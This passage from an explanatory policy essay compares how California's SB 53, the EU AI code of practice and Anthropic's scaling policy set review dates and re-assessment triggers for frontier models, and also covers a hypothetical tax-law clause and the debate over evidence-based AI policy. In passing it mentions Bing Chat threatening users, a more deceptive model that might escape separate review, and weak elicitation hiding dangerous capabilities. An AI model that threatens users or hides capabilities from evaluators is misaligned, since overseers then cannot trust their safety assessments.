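- California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, covers companies that train the largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models.
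- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's own policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

### Review dates

Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework at least once a year. The review can catch outdated procedures, but the law doesn't require the developer to repeat old tests on a model that hasn't changed. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

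SB 53 also sets a review date for its definitions. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a number like that can go out of date just as a failure rate can. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

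California's Department of Technology must assess the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. However, it can only recommend that the Legislature change them, so an outdated number stays in force until lawmakers act.

A deadline can also lower the quality of the evidence. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the delay improved the tests, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Rushed work is a reasonable concern because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and the company's review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. But a company that sets its own deadline can also extend it for convenience,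 and outsiders may be unable to tell which reason led to an extension.

### What counts as a large enough change

A model can change the day after a review, so all three texts also name events that require a new assessment.

| Text | Change that requires a new assessment or report | Deadline after the change | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Anything that materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks | Before release if the developer changed the model deliberately, otherwise a "reasonable" time | Every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
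| SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one | By the time of release | Yearly for the framework; every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, for risks from internal use |
| Anthropic's policy | A public model "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | On release for public models, 30 days for internal ones | A Risk Report every three to six months |

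The EU code has the broadest list, which includes further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses in products, and a serious incident involving a similar model. Better evaluation methods can also make an old assessment inadequate, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer that tested a snapshot in March might need a new report in September because researchers had found a better way to elicit the model's abilities.

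The code also requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons would no longer hold. Checking whether one of these conditions has occurred is easier than arguing later about what "material" means.

The six-month schedule has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already gone through the process. To meet the third exception, the model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on current benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier.

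This comparison works somewhat like a bridging test and avoids repeated work, but several models can depend on one old assessment. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer, which must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". Two companies can define the term differently and both comply. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that violations can cost up to $1 million each, but a prosecutor who alleges a missed report would probably have to start from the company's own definition.

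For public models, Anthropic's test for whether a new model needs a separate analysis is based on capability. A model that was more deceptive but no more capable would not clearly require one, although the next regular Risk Report would have to cover that model. The policy's section on timing sets how often Anthropic reports, but not how often it must rerun each evaluation.

The differences matter if a developer adds web search without changing the model. The EU code lists access to new tools as a ground for an update if the change is material. Under SB 53, the outcome depends on the developer's framework. Anthropic's policy would require a separate analysis only if the company judged the result significantly more capable or, for an internal model, significantly riskier.

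### Testing duties and flexible guidance

The EU code requires companies to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and doesn't itself state how often models fail at anything. The elicitation must match what a realistic attacker could achieve. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and normally requires independent testers as well. Companies must also give regulators at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that regulators can judge the results for themselves.

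This standard rises as methods improve, without amendments to the code. But "state of the art" has no fixed meaning, so a company can't be sure what regulators will expect in a few months. The experts who led the drafting proposed to reduce this uncertainty with continuing guidance from the European AI Office. They also wanted a review of the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

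Moving detail out of the law lets specialists replace an outdated test without waiting for parliament, but it can also make the requirement harder to enforce. Companies may ignore the Code of Practice and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Regulators would then have to judge each alternative separately.

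Anthropic's policy is easy to amend, and the company published five versions of it between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One of them revised the rules for assessments outside the regular schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. These changes may be improvements, but anyone who compares "below the threshold" in two reports has to check that the threshold is the same.

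Frequent rule changes also make it harder to hold a company to its commitments. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the newer policy's roadmap are not hard commitments. Anthropic's policy and the EU code both require a change log, which makes it easier to notice when a rule has been weakened but doesn't prevent it.

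### How the International AI Safety Report stays current

Officials use research summaries to write guidance, so the guidance is no more current than the summaries. The International AI Safety Report, one of the main summaries for governments, first appeared in January 2025. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), more than 100 experts contribute to the report, and over 30 countries and international organizations support it.

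Its leaders soon decided that one report a year was too slow. According to the first Key Update, as quoted by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, "significant changes can occur on a timescale of months", sometimes weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, they gave the example of reasoning models, which were new when the report came out but had millions of daily users by the update.

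According to the copies from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the *First key update* came out on 15 October 2025 and covers capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update*, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

Short updates let the experts revise the parts that had changed most without rewriting everything. But the first update came about nine months after the report, and subjects that neither update covered still had only the January evidence. A law that requires officials to consult the latest edition and its updates will therefore serve them better than one that cites the January edition by name.

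### Rewriting a clause about tax errors

A draft law based on the hypothetical tax study might contain this clause:

> Because language models answer 30% of income tax questions incorrectly, a business that uses one to prepare tax returns must have an accountant check every return.

The percentage describes only X, and even if a later system makes almost no mistakes, the clause still requires every check. The drafters could replace it with a duty to test:

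1. A business that uses an AI system to prepare tax returns must have an accountant check every return, unless the system has passed the tax authority's current test.
2. The business must test the system in the form it uses for customers. It must record the date, model version and settings, keep all the answers, and report every attempt.
3. A pass ends after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its search function or its reasoning mode.
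4. The authority must publish the method and the highest acceptable error rate in guidance, and use new questions for each test. It must review the method and the limit by 1 March 2028, and every two years after that.

The 30% can move to an explanatory note that gives the model and the month, where it serves only as an illustration.

The authority still has to choose an error limit and a number of questions. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that a system gets no more than 2% of questions wrong. With 150 questions, a system could pass only by making no mistakes, and one with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 22% of the time (0.99^150). With 1,000 questions, a system could make up to 12 mistakes and still pass, and the one with a 1% error rate would pass about 79% of the time. A fair test may therefore be too expensive for a small business, unless the authority or the software's supplier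 pays for it.

The new clause also makes the law less predictable. A business knew its obligations years ahead under the old clause, but now it could legally skip the accountant in March and break the law by doing the same in April, because its supplier had changed the model without telling anyone. A contract requiring the supplier to announce changes would help, though the supplier may itself depend on a floating name from another company.

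Enforcement also becomes harder. An inspector could check compliance with the old clause by asking whether an accountant had approved each return. Now the inspector also has to find out which model ran on a given day, in which configuration, and whether the test was fair. A business must report every attempt because it could otherwise keep testing until the system passed by chance. A system with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

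The third paragraph deliberately leaves out the word "material". This avoids disputes over which changes count, but a business would have to retest even after correcting a spelling mistake in the system's instructions. Adding "material" would prevent many pointless tests but bring back the problem with SB 53's undefined terms. A compromise would be to list a few harmless changes in the guidance, where the authority can revise the list as it learns more.

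### Whether to wait for firmer evidence

These methods affect how existing rules stay current, but lawmakers also disagree about how much evidence they need before passing a rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence favors delay and can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and may not publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so a policy that relies on existing evidence will neglect the ones that are harder to measure.

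Casper and his colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the appeal did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the appeal carefully, but they don't refute it, since some people ask for more evidence because they fear a bad rule, not because they want delay.

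The opposing views vary. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen authors led by Rishi Bommasani make a more moderate appeal. They ask for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for lighter rules.

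Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, since duties to assess risks and report incidents produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, and SB 53 later required versions of several, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

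The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests. They differ mainly over how burdensome process rules are. Casper and his colleagues consider the burden light, and they call the downside of a requirement to register a model practically negligible. A light burden is believable for registration but much less so for weeks of testing with outside evaluators, even if some large developers already do such testing voluntarily.

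Waiting for firm evidence is hard to justify if that means waiting for journal articles about current models. In Gabashvili's data for 2026, the newest model in the median journal article was 569 days old at publication. SB 53 took 265 days from proposal to enactment. If a bill were proposed the day such an article appeared and moved at the same speed, the model would be 834 days old when the bill became law. Each new release could reopen the question, so the standard might never be met.

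People who want a high standard of proof can avoid this problem by asking for firm evidence of patterns that outlast any one model, such as an error found across many companies' systems. They are also right that early evidence can be wrong or soon outdated. A ban based on a fault that developers then fix could deprive people of a useful product for years.

Lawmakers can sometimes get much better evidence by waiting a few weeks. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. But the later evidence existed because OpenAI had set a threshold and tested for it, which supports the case for requiring such tests early.

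If Casper and his colleagues are right, new models are less of a problem for process rules, because a duty to test doesn't depend on any particular result. Such a duty can still become useless, for instance if every new model passes the required test, so it needs a review date too. Their argument is less useful for deciding when a ban is justified.

The rewritten tax clause avoids part of this dispute because its restriction depends on each system's recent test result, but it still needs a default for untested systems. Casado's approach would let businesses use them until someone showed that they caused additional harm. The drafters chose caution and required an accountant for those systems. The EU code also leans toward caution, and calls for companies to consider where current trends may lead when the data don't yet allow a full assessment.

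The better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A taxpayer can usually correct a wrong return, so a legislature could reasonably allow untested systems for a trial period. Allowing an untested model would be much harder to defend if it might help someone build a weapon.
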